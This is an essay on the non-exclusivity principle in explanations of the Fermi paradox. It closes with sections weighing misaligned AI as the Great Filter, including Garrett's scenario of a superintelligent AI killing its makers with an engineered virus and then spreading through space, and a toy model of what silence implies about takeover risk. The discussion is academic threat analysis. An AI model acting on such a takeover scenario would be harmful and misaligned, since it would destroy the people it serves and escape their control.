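# The non-exclusivity principle in the Fermi paradox, and whether misaligned AI could be the Great Filter

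## What the principle says and why one exception matters

Under the non-exclusivity principle, a good explanation of why astronomers have found no alien civilizations has to cover every civilization, because a single exception could have filled the galaxy. Suppose someone proposes that aliens stay home because advanced societies turn to art and contemplation. That may be true of most of them. But if the galaxy has produced 10,000 such societies and one took up space travel instead, its descendants could by now have settled around most stars, including the Sun. The proposal wouldn't explain why they aren't here. David Brin, an astrophysicist and science-fiction writer, named the principle in *The Great Silence* (1983). The astronomer Michael Hart had made much the same argument in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975), and the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković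 restated the principle in *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), in a form that differs from both.

### The paradox, the silence and the filter

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the expectation that alien civilizations are common and old and the fact that we have seen no sign of them. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked colleagues at a lunch at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was. Fermi only raised the question, and the argument that aliens do not exist came from Hart, as the space news site Universe Today points out.

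Nikos Prantzos, in *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox* (2013), breaks the expectation that aliens should have reached us into four premises: (1) ours is not the only technological civilization in the galaxy; (2) it is typical, so it is neither the first nor the most advanced; (3) interstellar travel is not too difficult for civilizations slightly ahead of us, and some have begun to colonize; and (4) colonization is fast, taking less than a few hundred million years. If all four were true, colonists should have arrived, so anyone who explains the paradox has to say which premise is false. Some writers doubt that there is a paradox. Jonathan Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019), recall Robert Freitas's objection from 1985 that the argument assumes aliens would launch probes, some would be near the Sun now, and we could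 not have missed them. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that an empty galaxy is not surprising once we fully account for how uncertain the odds of life are.

Brin's phrase "the Great Silence" refers to the observation that we have detected no alien civilization. This covers both signals and artifacts, as his later Cato Unbound essay, *SETI, METI and the paradox of extraterrestrial life* (2014), makes explicit. Hart started from a narrower observation, which he called Fact A, that there are no beings from space on Earth now. The Great Silence is harder to explain, because aliens who left the Earth alone would account for Fact A but might still have rebuilt other stars and galaxies in ways we could see.

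The economist Robin Hanson further concluded in *The Great Filter* (1998) that something stops nearly all dead matter from ever becoming a civilization that expands visibly through space. He called this obstacle the Great Filter. He divided the path from dead matter to such a civilization into nine steps: the right kind of star system, self-reproducing molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, humanity's current stage, and an explosion of colonies. Since nothing among the billion trillion stars in our past universe seems to have completed the path, at least one step must be very improbable.

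An early filter acts before a species reaches our present stage. For example, life may almost never begin. A late filter acts after that stage, so it would still lie ahead of us. Hanson therefore thinks that discovering aliens would probably be bad news, because the easier it was to get as far as we have, the more of the filter remains to come. The non-exclusivity principle constrains late filters most, because a late filter has to stop civilizations that already exist, despite all their differences. If life almost never begins, there are hardly any civilizations whose conduct needs explaining.

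### Why one exception is enough

The argument depends on how long it would take to spread across the galaxy. Hart imagined ships traveling at a tenth of the speed of light, first to the 100 nearest stars, all within about 20 light-years. Those colonies would later send out expeditions of their own. With no pause between voyages, the frontier would move outward at a tenth of the speed of light and cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years. If each colony waited about as long as a voyage lasts before launching the next, the total time would roughly double.

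The time needed to cross the galaxy depends on how fast a civilization expands. In *Xenology*, a popular version of the 1983 paper, Brin used Eric Jones of Los Alamos's estimate of 60 million years, which was based on growth and emigration rates from the settlement of Polynesia. Ćirković puts the crossing time at between 1 million and 100 million years and calls it the Fermi-Hart timescale. The low end is for self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from local material and send them to other stars, though the paradox does not depend on such probes.

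William Newman and Carl Sagan calculated in 1981 that a civilization with zero population growth might need 10 billion years to spread across the galaxy, about as long as the galaxy has existed. That figure would resolve the problem, but Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, reexamined the earlier work on the maximum time, found it in error, and put the limit at less than 1 billion years.

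The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Ćirković took the median age of Earth-like planets to be 6.4 billion years, which makes the median planet about 1.9 billion years older than ours, give or take 0.7 billion. If a civilization on such a planet took as long to arise as we did, it has had time to cross the galaxy 19 times at the slow end of the Fermi-Hart timescale and 1,900 times at the fast end. It has had time to cross once even if a crossing takes a billion years.

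The figure of 6.4 billion years appears in Charles Lineweaver's *An Estimate of the Age Distribution of Terrestrial Planets in the Universe* as an average, not a median. Lineweaver also estimated that about 74 percent of Earth-like planets are older than the Earth. Later work has revised the age estimate, mostly upward. In *Terrestrial planets across space and time*, Zackrisson, Calissendorff and colleagues (2016) found mean ages of about 7 billion years for planets around Sun-like stars and 8 billion for those around red dwarfs, the small, dim stars that far outnumber them. Those planets are on average 2.8 and 3.9 billion years older than ours. Both calculations average over many galaxies, and giant elliptical galaxies hold the oldest planets, so neither is strictly a figure for the Milky Way. In *Beyond the Drake Equation*, Madau (2023) modelled the Sun's own neighbourhood, out to about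 330 light-years. The solar system is also younger than the median Earth-size planet with a temperate orbit there, and about a third of all stars in the region are more than 9 billion years old.

Reid (2007), in *Searching for Earth analogues around the nearest stars*, gives a dissenting estimate. Gas giants form more often around stars rich in heavy elements, which tend to be young. If rocky planets do the same, their systems near the Sun have a median age of only about 3 billion years, and the Earth is older than most. Surveys have since found at most a weak link between heavy elements and small planets, and Madau assumed none.

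The argument would probably hold even if Reid's figure is right. It needs only one civilization that started early, and we can infer little about the earliest ones from the median. If crossing the galaxy takes 100 million years, a civilization 200 million years ahead of us has had time to do it twice, and under each of these estimates some planets could be far older than that lead requires. But a planet's age sets only an upper limit on the age of any civilization there, so the argument also requires that some old planets produced civilizations on roughly the Earth's schedule.

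Hart made the same point in terms of coincidence. On his assumptions, 2 million years is a generous allowance for one crossing, and the galaxy's age is about 5,000 times that. If aliens exist but have not had time to reach us, then the first species able and willing to travel between stars took about 10 billion years to appear, and we followed less than 2 million years later.

The exception doesn't have to be a whole species. Hanson observes that it takes only a few individuals of one species to try to fill a new niche, even if all other life is uninterested. He gives the example of imperial China, which closed itself to exploration for a time while competing peoples explored instead. On this view, a civilization could expand even if almost all its members were content to stay home, provided it let a minority leave.

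### Hart, Brin and Ćirković on what an explanation owes

Hart aimed the argument at what he called sociological explanations, those that rest on how aliens choose to live or behave. In his example, the inhabitants of Vega III in 600,000 BC care about spiritual contemplation and not about space travel. That would explain why they did not visit Earth that year, but cultures change, and the Vegans might feel differently a thousand years later. Even if they never changed, we would still need a reason why nobody came from Procyon or Altair. A sociological explanation suffices, in Hart's words, only if "it will apply to every race in the Galaxy, and at every time", so even a mechanism that works 90 percent of the time is not enough.

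Brin made this into a general assumption about the universe. A lecturer's summary of his 1983 paper, *The 'Great Silence'*, paraphrases the assumption as saying that diversity will prevail unless some mechanism enforces conformity. Anyone who claims that all aliens behave alike must therefore explain what makes them do so. Brin applied this reasoning to quarantine, the idea that aliens deliberately leave us alone. The stars around us change as the galaxy rotates, so the Sun might spend one epoch among environmentally minded aliens and, ten million years later, enter the territory of less scrupulous ones. Quarantine would need some cultural uniformity across the galaxy, which Brin thought was hard to achieve when nothing can travel faster than light.

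At the end of his 1983 survey, Brin was left with two hypotheses "wholly consistent with observation and with non-exclusivity", in a passage reprinted in Science Frontiers' *The 'great silence'* (1984). He called them "Deadly Probes" and "Ecological Holocaust", and found both depressing. In the first, one hostile species sends out self-replicating machines that destroy any newcomer whose radio signals they pick up, so everyone else falls silent whatever their own inclinations. In the second, waves of settlers ruin the living worlds they occupy, and new intelligence takes a very long time to appear there.

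Ćirković treats non-exclusivity as a rule of causal parsimony, under which we should prefer, among hypotheses that would resolve the paradox, those that involve fewer local causes. The preference is a matter of degree, so an explanation that needs ten thousand separate causes is worse than one that needs three, but it remains a candidate if we find nothing better. Ćirković also lists the principle among the assumptions that generate the paradox, along with the assumption that our place in the universe is typical. Rejecting the principle is therefore one way to resolve the paradox, but that means accepting a great many coincidences.

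One example shows how the formulations differ. Suppose that all civilizations destroy themselves soon after they develop nuclear weapons. This hypothesis covers every civilization, so it has the scope that Hart requires, and Ćirković grants that it would resolve the paradox. He objects to its structure, because the wars on different planets are unconnected, each with its own rulers and quarrels, yet all of them have to end the same way. By Brin's standard, the hypothesis is incomplete until someone explains what would make species with different biology and politics all destroy themselves. Hart also rejects it, but because he finds it implausible that nuclear war destroyed every one of 10,000 civilizations, though it may have destroyed one or two.

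Conversely, an explanation that Ćirković considers good can fail Hart's condition. His example is a gamma-ray burst, an intense flash of radiation that could cause mass extinctions over a large part of the galaxy and so halt evolution towards technological society on many planets at once. This single cause would fail Hart's condition if even one civilization grew up in a region that the radiation missed. In practice, few causes and wide coverage tend to go together, since every additional independent cause is another chance for an exception.

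Ćirković calls an explanation "exclusive" or "soft" if it needs many separate local causes to give the same result everywhere, and "non-exclusive" or "hard" if a few causes act on many civilizations at once. Exclusive explanations are therefore the weaker kind. The terms are easy to confuse because in ordinary English an exclusive explanation sounds like one that rules out its rivals, and non-exclusive explanations sound like ones that could all be true together. One way to remember Ćirković's meaning is that an exclusive explanation leaves out civilizations that lack the right local cause. "Hard" is a term of praise here, unrelated to the "hard steps" in Hanson's paper, which are improbable stages in evolution.

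### The monocultural fallacy

In 2014, Wright and colleagues gave the name "monocultural fallacy" to the error Hart had described, which is to take a story that could be true of one culture of one alien species and apply it to every culture of every species throughout the history of the galaxy. They consider this point the most underappreciated of Hart's arguments. Their many examples of the fallacy include the explanations that aliens do not wish to travel, wreck their climate, destroy themselves with nuclear weapons, or lose themselves in computer simulations.

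The new name shifts the emphasis a little. Hart considered possible exceptions among races and at different times. Wright and colleagues also consider cultures within a species, so a species with many nations offers many chances of an exception. They reason the same way about energy use on Earth. One country may stop increasing its energy supply, but that does not mean humanity will stop forever.

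A sociological explanation is more plausible if spacefaring species have arisen only a handful of times, because it then has to hold for only those few species. Wright and colleagues agree with this. But the argument grants that intelligent life is rare, which is consistent with Hart's original conclusion. In Hanson's terms, most of the filter would then be early, leaving little for the habits of the few species that got through it to explain.

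## Testing explanations from alien behaviour and self-destruction

Whether alien behaviour can explain the silence depends on how many civilizations there have been and on whether one cause acts on all of them. As an illustration rather than an estimate, suppose N civilizations have arisen and each stays silent with probability p, whether because it dies out, hides or never leaves home. If their fates are independent, the probability that all stay silent is p^N. With p at 0.99, a hundred civilizations all stay silent about 37 percent of the time, but a thousand do so only about 0.004 percent of the time. For a thousand civilizations to have an even chance of all staying silent, p has to be about 0.9993, or roughly one exception in 1,400. This is why *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, remarks that self-destruction by 99 percent of civilizations would do little to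 resolve the paradox.

If all the civilizations have the same unknown p, and we spread our belief about it evenly between 0 and 1, their outcomes are no longer independent. The probability that all N stay silent is then the average of p^N over that range, which is 1/(N + 1). For a thousand civilizations this is 1 in 1,001, over twenty times the figure for a fixed p of 0.99, even though our average guess for p is only 0.5. With p fixed at 0.5, the probability would be about 10^-301. Nearly all of the increase comes from the small chance that p is very close to 1.

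| Number of civilizations | All silent, if each independently has p = 0.99 | p needed for an even chance, if independent | All silent, if they share one unknown p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 95% | 0.87 | 1 in 6 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.993 | 1 in 101 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.9993 | 1 in 1,001 |
| 10,000 | about 2 × 10^-44 | 0.99993 | 1 in 10,001 |

So an explanation from behaviour is much stronger if it gives us reason to think that something pushes p close to 1 everywhere at once. That would be bad news for us. If we start from the even spread and then learn that a thousand civilizations all stayed silent, the probability that the next one, which could be ours, will also stay silent is 1,001 in 1,002. Ćirković argues, without the arithmetic, that if self-destruction explains the silence, humanity is overwhelmingly likely to destroy itself too.

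The galaxy may have produced far more than a thousand civilizations. The Drake equation estimates the number of detectable civilizations by multiplying factors such as the rate of star formation and the fraction of planets with life. In *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, Crawford (2026) uses its most optimistic version, in which one new civilization appears every year, or about 10 billion over the galaxy's history. Causes that silence each civilization independently would then have to fail less than once in 14 billion cases to give a 50% chance of a silent galaxy.

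### Quarantine, war, tyranny and transcendence

John Ball's 1973 zoo hypothesis is a form of the quarantine idea in which the aliens also stay hidden. Crawford considers it the most plausible way to reconcile a galaxy full of civilizations with our lack of evidence for them, but finds that it too fails, because there is no reason many civilizations would all follow the same rules for the zoo. Crawford concludes that technological civilizations have probably been rare. Crawford also thinks Brin preferred an explanation like the zoo hypothesis in 1983, which is hard to square with Brin's objection that quarantine needs cultural uniformity.

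A quarantine could have a single cause if one old civilization policed all the others. Wright and colleagues argue that such an arrangement might not last, because once messages take longer than a lifetime to arrive, settlements around different stars can't act together and one species becomes many cultures. They acknowledge that faster-than-light communication would solve this problem.

The zoo hypothesis is also hard to test, since sufficiently powerful aliens could hide anything they wanted to. Crawford suggests a partial solution, which is to search lunar soil for micron-sized grains of unusual alloys. A spacefaring civilization produces debris, and starlight pushes the smallest specks into interstellar space. Even aliens trying to stay hidden might be unable to stop these specks from drifting into the solar system, so the search might give some evidence of how many such civilizations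 there have been.

Nuclear self-destruction has the problem described earlier, that unconnected wars all have to end the same way. Ćirković adds that the list of possible causes has grown to include biotechnology, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and geoengineering, and has the same reservations about all of them. A longer list does raise p, since a civilization that survives one danger may succumb to another. But self-destruction also has to happen on every inhabited planet within a fairly short window, before colonies spread. Wright and colleagues accept that even a constant risk of extinction makes extinction inevitable eventually, and they think the risk may well grow with technology. But they argue that this holds only while a single disaster can reach everyone. A self-sufficient colony on another planet can resettle the home world, and colonies around other stars can carry on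 without it. Expansion then continues as long as colonies typically launch successful ships more often than they die out.

Permanent totalitarianism could explain the Fermi paradox without requiring civilizations to die out. In the version Ćirković discusses, civilizations slip into it, perhaps to prevent their own destruction, and then lose interest in the outside universe. Ćirković ranks this explanation as low on non-exclusivity as nuclear war, because the political histories of different planets are not correlated. The totalitarian states would also have to be inward-looking, since some might otherwise expand aggressively.

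Transcendence, the idea that advanced civilizations turn into something we wouldn't recognize as a civilization, is harder to test because nobody has specified how it would happen. The idea goes back to the Russian space pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky in 1933. If transcendence followed from the nature of intelligence, one cause would act on every civilization, but if it were a choice, every society would have to make it and leave nobody behind. Ćirković says we can't estimate how closely such events would be correlated or be confident that they would resolve the paradox.

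### The sustainability solution

The Fermi paradox usually rests on Hart's expectation that aliens would colonize the galaxy as we have colonized the Earth. In *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) argue that if we extrapolate from human history, we should also include the populations that didn't keep growing exponentially. Those that grow exponentially often use up the resources they depend on, as may have happened on Easter Island, and others, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari, don't grow that way at all. Exponential growth may therefore be unsustainable for civilizations in general, in which case those that exist would either have grown too slowly to reach us or have expanded and collapsed. Haqq-Misra and Baum conclude from the silence only that no exponentially expanding civilization exists, and that other civilizations might.

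This explanation offers a more plausible shared cause than nuclear war does, because no civilization can keep growing exponentially. McInnes's "light cage limit" of 2002 illustrates the constraint with a related argument. If a civilization's demand for resources grows by 1 percent a year and it meets that demand from an expanding sphere of space, the sphere's edge would have to move faster than light once its radius reached about 300 light-years.

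Wright and colleagues agree that growth must hit limits, but they don't accept that hitting them leads to silence. They ask why rapid growth would end in permanent collapse instead of slowing down, why collapse would stop colonization as well as growth, and why this would happen to every colony of every species. The light cage argument treats a civilization hundreds of light-years across as one economy that collapses together, but distant colonies would survive or fail more or less independently.

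Their more damaging point is that colonization doesn't need population growth. In their model, ships travel at 30 kilometres a second, comparable to our own interplanetary probes, and go no further than about 33 light-years. Each colony launches one ship every 10,000 years, and technology never improves. The galaxy still fills up within their limit of a billion years, largely because drifting stars carry colonies into new neighbourhoods. A society with a stable population could launch ships this rarely for many reasons, and would have longer to do it if it lived sustainably. Haqq-Misra and Baum themselves say that slow-growing civilizations might be capable of colonizing space. So the universal part of their explanation, the limit on exponential growth, doesn't account for the silence. A lasting failure to send out even occasional ships would account for it, but that failure isn't universal.

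### A hard explanation for comparison

Ćirković's example of a hard explanation, the gamma-ray burst, draws on a 1999 proposal by James Annis, in which each burst in our galaxy resets the development of intelligence on many planets. Civilizations would then have had only the time since the last reset to develop, which may be much shorter than the age of the galaxy. Bursts come from massive, short-lived stars, so they should have become rarer as the galaxy's rate of star formation fell. On this view, bursts have only recently become rare enough for civilizations to develop, and any other civilizations would be roughly as old as ours.

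In the calculation above, gamma-ray bursts reduce N, the number of civilizations old enough to have spread. This single physical process could explain the absence of visible civilizations without requiring thousands of them, each with its own political history, to behave the same way. But the bursts may not reduce N enough. Ćirković accepts that pockets of old habitable planets could escape by chance, and a civilization that had spread from such a pocket across much of the galaxy would be too large for later bursts to sterilize, as Wright and colleagues point out. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* also checks how much correlations due to gamma-ray bursts would change its results, and finds a modest effect.

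### Objections to the principle

One objection is that an explanation needs to be almost perfectly reliable only if N is large. If only five civilizations have ever arisen, p need only be 0.87 for an even chance that all are silent, and a common alien preference for staying home might well be that strong. Wright and colleagues reply that this argument concedes that intelligent life is rare. It does, but the preference still matters because something has to explain why those five are silent.

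A stronger objection is that separate societies may converge because they face the same conditions. Ćirković (2005), in *Permanence*, examines an example from a novel by Karl Schroeder. Intelligence is an adaptation like any other, and natural selection keeps it only while it is useful. Over millions of years, descendants who survive without tools replace those who depend on a fragile technological society. Natural selection operates wherever there is life, so the cause is shared even though the planets have no contact. Ćirković replies that a civilization could foresee the danger and build layers of safeguards, each taking over when the previous one fails, and could keep adding to them. There is no clear reason why every such system must eventually fail.

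Another possible explanation is a limit on technology. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) starts from the premise that the most mundane feasible explanation is the most likely, and considers how limits to technological development would affect both the traces civilizations leave and their motivation to explore. A limit set by physics would apply to every civilization, so it easily meets the requirement for a common cause. But the limit would have to be low. Our probes already travel at the speed Wright and colleagues assume, so the obstacle would have to be something other than speed, perhaps the difficulty of keeping a ship or colony working for many thousands of years.

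One can also fairly object that the simpler explanation needn't be true. Ćirković's preference for few causes is reasonable when the alternative is many independent and fallible ones, because universal silence would then be improbable. Where N is small or p is known to be very high, there is little reason for the preference except tidiness. Ćirković also concedes that nobody has found a clearly non-exclusive solution that meets every other methodological demand. The gamma-ray burst explanation, for instance, requires us to give up the assumption that conditions in the galaxy have changed only gradually.

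Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, allow that a "patchwork solution" combining several explanations may be the best we can do. They propose that advanced societies move to the cold outer galaxy, where computing takes less energy. Ćirković later admitted that this proposal modestly violates non-exclusivity, because it depends on how widely such societies put efficiency first.

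A patchwork of causes can be effective even if each one is imperfect. Suppose civilizations face four unrelated obstacles, each of which stops 90 percent of those that reach it. Only one in 10,000 gets through, so there is about a 90 percent chance that a thousand civilizations would all be silent. But if there were 10 billion civilizations, as in Crawford's example, about a million would get through. A patchwork reduces how reliable each cause must be, but it still requires common causes, because we would need to know why each obstacle occurs on every planet.

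### Brin's feudalism hypothesis

Brin's 2014 Cato Unbound essay proposes a cause of this kind. In most human societies that developed farming and metals, a small class of owners and priests came to rule everyone else and passed its position to its children. Brin calls this an "attractor state", a condition that societies tend to fall into and that then sustains itself. Metal weapons let a few people coerce many, and the winners have more descendants and suppress potential rivals. If the same happens on other planets, ruling castes who fear change may never permit spaceflight. Brin places this among the "top ten" explanations of the paradox.

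An attractor meets Brin's 1983 demand for a mechanism that enforces conformity. Unlike a shared taste for contemplation, it describes a process that could drive very different societies to the same outcome without any contact between them. An attractor is therefore a reason to expect a high p on many planets at once.

But the mechanism as Brin describes it is too weak to meet the 1983 standard, because Brin says only that "most species" would stagnate. Humanity, the only species we can check, has spent the last two centuries in what Brin calls a diamond-shaped society, with a large and empowered middle class, and reached space during that time. Brin regards this as an unstable exception, but a short exception may be enough to reach space. If a feudal society had one such lapse every 100,000 years, it would have ten opportunities in a million years. The tendency towards feudalism may also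 depend on our ancestry, and Brin asks in the same essay whether our models of human nature would apply to the descendants of wolves, tigers or ants. Feudal societies can also explore, and monarchies paid for many of the European voyages of the fifteenth century.

The hypothesis is therefore the right kind of explanation, but it is too weak to resolve the Fermi paradox alone. It could contribute alongside other explanations, which may be all Brin intended, since the essay describes such hypotheses as ways of lowering one factor or another in the Drake equation.

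### An empty galaxy without a universal mechanism

All of these explanations assume that many civilizations arose. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord question that assumption in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, and they use a toy model to show how it can mislead. In the model, the probability that intelligent life arises at a given star is the product of nine factors. All we know about each factor is that it lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. The usual practice is to take the middle value, 0.1, for all nine, which gives a probability of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilizations, and the probability that it contains none is 3.7 × 10^-44.

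If we instead draw each factor at random from its range and repeat this many times, the galaxy is empty 21.45 percent of the time. The average number of civilizations is still 100, but a few draws with very large numbers pull that average up, and the median expected number is only about 9. A few low factors are enough to make the product tiny. The effect is the same as when all stars share one unknown p. If life is harder to start than we thought, it is harder everywhere, so the stars are not independent trials with known odds.

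"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" puts most of the uncertainty about the real galaxy in the origin of life, where it estimates that our ignorance spans at least 200 orders of magnitude. Before accounting for the silence, its model gives a 52 percent probability that we are alone in the galaxy and 38 percent that we are alone in the observable universe. The observation that nobody has settled our part of the galaxy raises these to 99.6 and 85 percent. It also cuts the median estimate for the fraction of planets with life by a factor of about 10^37, but hardly changes the median estimate for how long a civilization lasts. On this account, explaining the silence doesn't require a mechanism that makes all civilizations hide, stagnate or die, because there may never have been any others.

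Critics argue that the result depends heavily on an unusual treatment of the origin of life, and that other plausible settings bring the paradox back. The choice does matter a great deal, but the authors report that making life's origin 10 billion times easier in the median case has only a minor effect, because the range of possibilities extends to far lower probabilities. They also find that the improbable step remains more likely to lie in our past unless the uncertainty about past steps shrinks below about seven orders of magnitude. Restoring the paradox requires showing that we know much more than that about how life and intelligence begin. After eliminating the alternatives, Crawford also thinks that one or more of the biological steps is very improbable.

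The model is weaker as evidence against a universal silencing mechanism. It assumes that between 1 and 100 percent of intelligent species become detectable, which excludes from the start any shared cause that stops more than 99 percent of them from doing so. The paper acknowledges that there are no clear arguments for these limits, and that its conclusion about where the improbable step lies could change if the fraction were radically uncertain.

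## Why an AI that spreads through space would not explain the silence

Unlike the other possible causes of self-destruction, artificial intelligence might leave behind something able to travel to other stars. Bailey (2023), in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, and Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, nevertheless propose AI as the Great Filter. Garrett argues that superintelligent AI, meaning AI more intelligent than its makers, ends civilizations before they can settle several planets. Technical civilizations would then typically last less than 200 years.

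### How Garrett gets to 200 years

A civilization spread over several planets could survive an AI disaster on one of them, but Garrett expects civilizations everywhere to face this danger before they have spread that far. AI is largely a problem of computation and could improve itself with few physical constraints, whereas settling other planets requires a lot of energy, better materials and a way to keep people alive in space. Garrett thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few decades, while a self-sustaining settlement elsewhere may take many decades or even centuries.

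Garrett then puts the short lifetime into an optimistic version of the Drake equation, in which a new civilization appears in the galaxy about once a century. If each lasts 100 to 200 years, only one or two exist at any time. Our radio telescopes observe small patches of sky, so they would probably have missed those civilizations.

This explains why we hear no radio signals, but whether it explains the lack of expansion depends on how many civilizations have ever existed. If one arises per century, about 100 million have arisen over 10 billion years. If their fates are independent, then for there to be at least an even chance that none of them spread, each must have had no more than about a 1 in 144 million chance of escaping collapse. Garrett says only that "almost all" of them collapse. Exceptions are easy to imagine, such as a species that has a second habitable planet nearby or is slow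 to invent computers.

Whether the AI outlives its makers also matters. Garrett describes two kinds of disaster. In one, AI-controlled weapons escalate a conflict into something like nuclear war, which destroys both the makers and their machines. In the other, a superintelligent AI comes to see its makers as a nuisance and kills them, perhaps with an engineered virus. The AI survives the second kind, and Garrett accepts that the resulting "post-biological" civilization would be especially well adapted to space and could spread throughout the galaxy.

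We see no civilizations spanning many stars, so Garrett infers that something stops post-biological civilizations too, and suggests that civilizations trigger calamities that end both kinds, biological and post-biological. But of these calamities, only war would explain why the AI dies as well. Garrett's explanation therefore faces the same difficulty as nuclear self-destruction.

### The argument that AI takeover filters nothing

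The researcher Katja Grace appears to have been the first to make the main counterargument, in 2010. It concerns misaligned AI, which pursues goals that its makers did not intend and would not endorse. The argument has four premises: (1) a misaligned AI able to destroy its makers could also spread through space; (2) among many such AIs, at least some would; (3) we would be able to see the results; and (4) we see nothing of the kind. If AI takeover were what stops most civilizations, we should see the AIs that replaced them. Hanson's filter is whatever prevents visible expansion, whether by the original civilization or by an AI that replaces it, so an AI that kills its makers and then settles the galaxy would not be the filter.

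Gregory Lewis defends the same conclusion in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, arguing that we have neither observed such an AI nor been wiped out by one. The conclusion is only that AI is not the main component of the filter. AI could still kill many civilizations, including ours, if something else accounts for most of the silence.

The best evidence that such an AI could spread comes from Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013), which estimates the resources needed to send self-replicating probes to every galaxy we could still reach. Their plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet and launch the material into orbit around the Sun as more solar collectors, which power more mining. Under their assumptions, including five years to process each batch of material, this would take Mercury apart in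 31 years. The result would be a Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors that captures much of a star's light.

They then calculated how long the swarm would need to power the launches. The part of each probe that copies itself would weigh 30 grams, and most of the rest would be fuel for slowing down. Fusion-powered probes travelling at 80 percent of the speed of light could reach about 760 million galaxies, and launching two at each would take six hours of the swarm's output. If the self-copying part weighed 500 tons instead, which they treat as an upper bound, the launches would take about 11,400 years, still a short time compared with the age of the galaxy.

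Nobody has built machines like these, and the plan assumes that AI and self-replication are achievable and that any task can be automated. But a superintelligent AI that had outlived its makers would already have much of this technology. A virus might be enough to kill its makers, but to survive without them the AI would need power stations, mines and factories that run without help. Garrett finds it hard to imagine that a superintelligence would still need its makers' support, and anyone who agrees has little reason to doubt that it could also build spacecraft.

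Intergalactic travel also increases the number of possible exceptions. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies if they set out 2 billion years ago. If each of those galaxies had produced one civilization with advanced AI by then, the probability of each sending probes here would have to be below about 1 in 3.7 million for there to be an even chance that none had.

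Whether an AI would want to spread depends on its goals. Popov's article describes AI as a "rationality filter" because humans go to space partly for prestige, a motive that a rational AI would lack. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), which responds to both Popov and Garrett, accepts the point about prestige but argues that other goals could make it rational to send probes, such as preserving knowledge, studying rare living worlds or protecting itself from disaster. Extra energy and material also help with a wide range of goals. However, the paper defends only quiet expansion, such as through small probes and archives, so it supports the claim that some AIs would travel better than it supports the claim that we would see them.

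The non-exclusivity principle counts against AI takeover as an explanation in two ways. First, AI would have to kill every civilization, and some will be careful, lucky or slow. Second, even if AI did kill them all, every resulting AI would have to stay quiet. A misaligned AI has goals its makers didn't intend, and there is little reason to expect every civilization to make the same mistake.

AIs may, however, have less internal dissent than the species they replace. Hanson's point that a few dissenters are enough to start an expansion assumes that the majority lets them leave, and a single AI in full control of its planet might have no dissenters. Each civilization would then be more likely to act as a unit, but AIs on different planets would be no more likely to agree with each other.

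Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, calculates how rarely galaxies must have launched self-spreading technology if most of the universe is still free of it. The model covers any such technology that stops observers like us from arising in the galaxies it reaches. The fraction of the universe filled by now is f = 1 − exp(−kλ), where λ is the rate of launches per galaxy and k depends on how fast the technology spreads, when the first launches could have begun and how the universe has expanded. If the technology spreads at a tenth of the speed of light and the earliest launches came 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, one launch per million galaxies would fill half the universe by now. Ten times as many launches would fill 99.9 percent. Near the speed of light, one launch per billion galaxies would fill half.

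Our existence alone doesn't show that the universe is mostly empty, as Kipping acknowledges, because we could only have arisen in a part that nobody had filled. For the same reason, the fact that no AI has wiped us out is weaker evidence than Lewis suggests. The argument relies mainly on the fact that we don't see filled regions elsewhere. Collectors around a star have to give off as heat the energy they absorb, so large-scale use of starlight should be detectable in the infrared. However, an AI that stayed small or travelled at almost the speed of light might escape notice.

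### What silence implies about the danger from AI

AI could destroy us without being the Great Filter, because an AI that destroys its makers could still spread visibly through space. Suppose that 100 civilizations within view have built advanced AI, and that each has an independent probability e of leading to visible expansion, either by its members or by the AI. The probability of seeing no expansion is then about exp(−100e), so an even chance of silence requires e to be about 0.7 percent.

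A fraction a of civilizations lose control to a misaligned AI, which expands visibly with probability m. The rest have an aligned AI, one that does what its makers want, and expand visibly with probability g. Then e = am + (1 − a)g. The table compares a world where 10 percent of civilizations lose control with one where 90 percent do.

| Who expands visibly | Chance of silence if 10% fall to AI | Chance of silence if 90% fall to AI | What silence favours |
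| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both kinds, with probability 5% | 0.7% | 0.7% | Neither world |
| Only misaligned AIs, with probability 5% | 61% | 1.1% | Few takeovers, by 55 to 1 |
| Only civilizations with aligned AI, with probability 5% | 1.1% | 61% | Many takeovers, by 55 to 1 |

If aligned and misaligned AIs are equally likely to expand, the probability of alignment, *a*, drops out of the equation, so silence is no evidence about it. Silence is evidence against takeover if only misaligned AIs expand, and evidence for takeover if only aligned AIs do.

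It isn't obvious whether a misaligned AI would expand more than people who kept control of their AI. The misaligned AI might have an open-ended goal and nobody to restrain it. The people might choose to leave other worlds alone, but they might also want to settle them, and a minority could do so even if most did not.

The ratios in the table are also too large, because they assume that the 100 civilizations exist. If there is instead an even chance that nobody else is in view, as there might be if life rarely begins, the sky would be silent at least half the time whatever AIs do, and the ratio of 55 to 1 falls to about 1.6 to 1. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* makes the general point that silence can't be strong evidence about late filters while early ones remain reasonably likely. If, in addition, misaligned AIs expand 6 percent of the time and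 aligned ones 4 percent, silence favours the world with few takeovers by only 1.01 to 1, which should hardly change anyone's estimate of the danger.

### Should an empty sky make us worry less?

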